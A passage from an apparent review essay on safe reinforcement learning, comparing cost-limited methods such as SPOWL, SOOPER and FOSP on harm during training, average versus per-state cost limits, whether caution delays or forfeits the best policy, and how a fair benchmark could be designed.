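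A lower cost limit does not guarantee less harm. Latyshev and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian on the button task with cost limits of 2 and 25 per episode. With the lower limit, the agent earned less reward (0.2 compared with 3.7) and had a higher cost (43.7 compared with 33.6).

The results for FOSP show that, in favourable conditions, an agent can be cautious without losing much reward. Averaged over five tasks, FOSP earned about a fifth less reward than DreamerV3 and reduced the cost per episode from about 170 to about 0.5.

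### Safety after training and safety during it

SPOWL's final cost on the first task was 1.5 per episode, but it averaged 0.0133 per step over the whole of training, or about 66,500 in total over 5 million steps. The planner without a limit accumulated about 257,500, so SPOWL prevented roughly three quarters of the harm during training. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations and say their next goal is to reduce them.

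Buyers of a robot trained in simulation and sold with a fixed policy need to know only its final cost. For a robot that learns in a hospital, the total cost during learning matters more. In the same data, the planner without a limit incurs a cost of about 0.05 per step. At that rate, an unrestricted warm-up of 200,000 steps might add roughly 10,000 to the total.

Wendl and colleagues use a stricter measure for SOOPER, reporting the largest cost recorded at any point in training, so a good final policy cannot offset a bad early period. But each estimate is usually an average over 128 runs, so a single disastrous run can still go unnoticed.

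### A limit on the average and a limit on every state

Like ActSafe and SOOPER, SafeDreamer and SPOWL limit only expected cost. Suppose that in the corridor a fall has a cost of 1, h is 0.1 and the budget is 0.05 per episode. Always entering would exceed the budget, but the agent may enter at random half the time, which gives an average value of 5.35. It still runs the full 10 percent risk in each episode when it enters. A limit on every state would forbid entering whenever a pit is possible, as SageDynX does.

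The two kinds of limit converge as the budget approaches zero. If every violation costs at least 1, the probability of any violation in an episode can't exceed the expected cost. A budget of 0.01 therefore keeps that probability to at most 1 percent, while a budget of 25 doesn't limit it at all. To keep the total probability below 1 percent over 1,000 episodes, the budget would have to be 0.00001 per episode. Confirming by trial that a policy meets that budget would take about 300,000 episodes without a violation.

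Even if each short plan allows few violations, they can add up over an episode. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that if each three-step plan may contain up to one violation, a 200-step episode can contain about 70.

A fatal hazard therefore requires either a limit on every state or a physical barrier. Wendl and colleagues say that making limits hold with high probability in particular states is an open problem for methods like theirs.

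### Lost for good or only delayed?

Caution can permanently exclude the best policy in any method that stops learning, such as SPiDR or offline learners like MOPO. It can also do so in ActSafe when only unsafe policies connect the starting policies to the best one, as between the slow walk and the fast run.

Defenders of caution can cite the regret bound for SOOPER, which implies that, under strong assumptions about the fallback policy and the dynamics, a cautious agent still reaches the best safe policy, but later.

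Even a delay can amount to a permanent loss. If the corridor is a shortcut and the agent stays on the known route for n steps before entering, it earns

5 + 5γⁿ

in total, with γ = 0.9. After a delay of 10 steps this is 6.7, and after 50 it is 5.03, almost the same as never entering. With γ = 0.999, the known route is worth 500 and the shortcut 1,000, and a delay of 50 steps still leaves 976. Caution is therefore much easier to justify for an agent that will operate for a long time.

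Both sides are right about different environments. If experience in safe places reveals what lies just beyond them, a cautious agent that keeps learning will eventually reach those areas too. Otherwise, it needs outside information. A simulator or mentor could provide a safe fast run as a second starting point, which the agent could then improve on without passing through the dangerous speeds. More starting knowledge can therefore reduce both accidents and the reward lost to caution.

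### A fair comparison

The SOOPER experiments come closest to a fair test because every method started from the same policy on each task. However, the experiments leave out failures that occurred while people obtained that policy or tuned the methods.

A better test would give every method the same cost function, recorded runs, imperfect simulator and cautious policy, to be used in whatever way suits the method. Researchers would count every failure in the test environment, including those during warm-ups, recorded runs and trials to choose settings such as λ. They would compare the reward over the whole run with that of the best policy that meets the limit, which they could compute because they built the environment.

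The test should include one environment where gradual safe changes lead to the best policy and another where they can't reach it. Some hazards should be missing from the recordings, and some falls should end the run permanently. The researchers would then repeat the test, giving the agent less in advance each time, and finally nothing.

If optimistic methods with the full package failed as rarely as cautious ones, the package would explain the low failure rate. If the cautious methods' reward kept rising towards that of the best safe policy, caution would only be delaying the improvement. If their reward levelled off below that of the best safe policy, even in the environment without a gap, caution would be ruling out good policies unnecessarily. The researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each method to distinguish reliably between fatal-failure rates of 1 and 2 percent.
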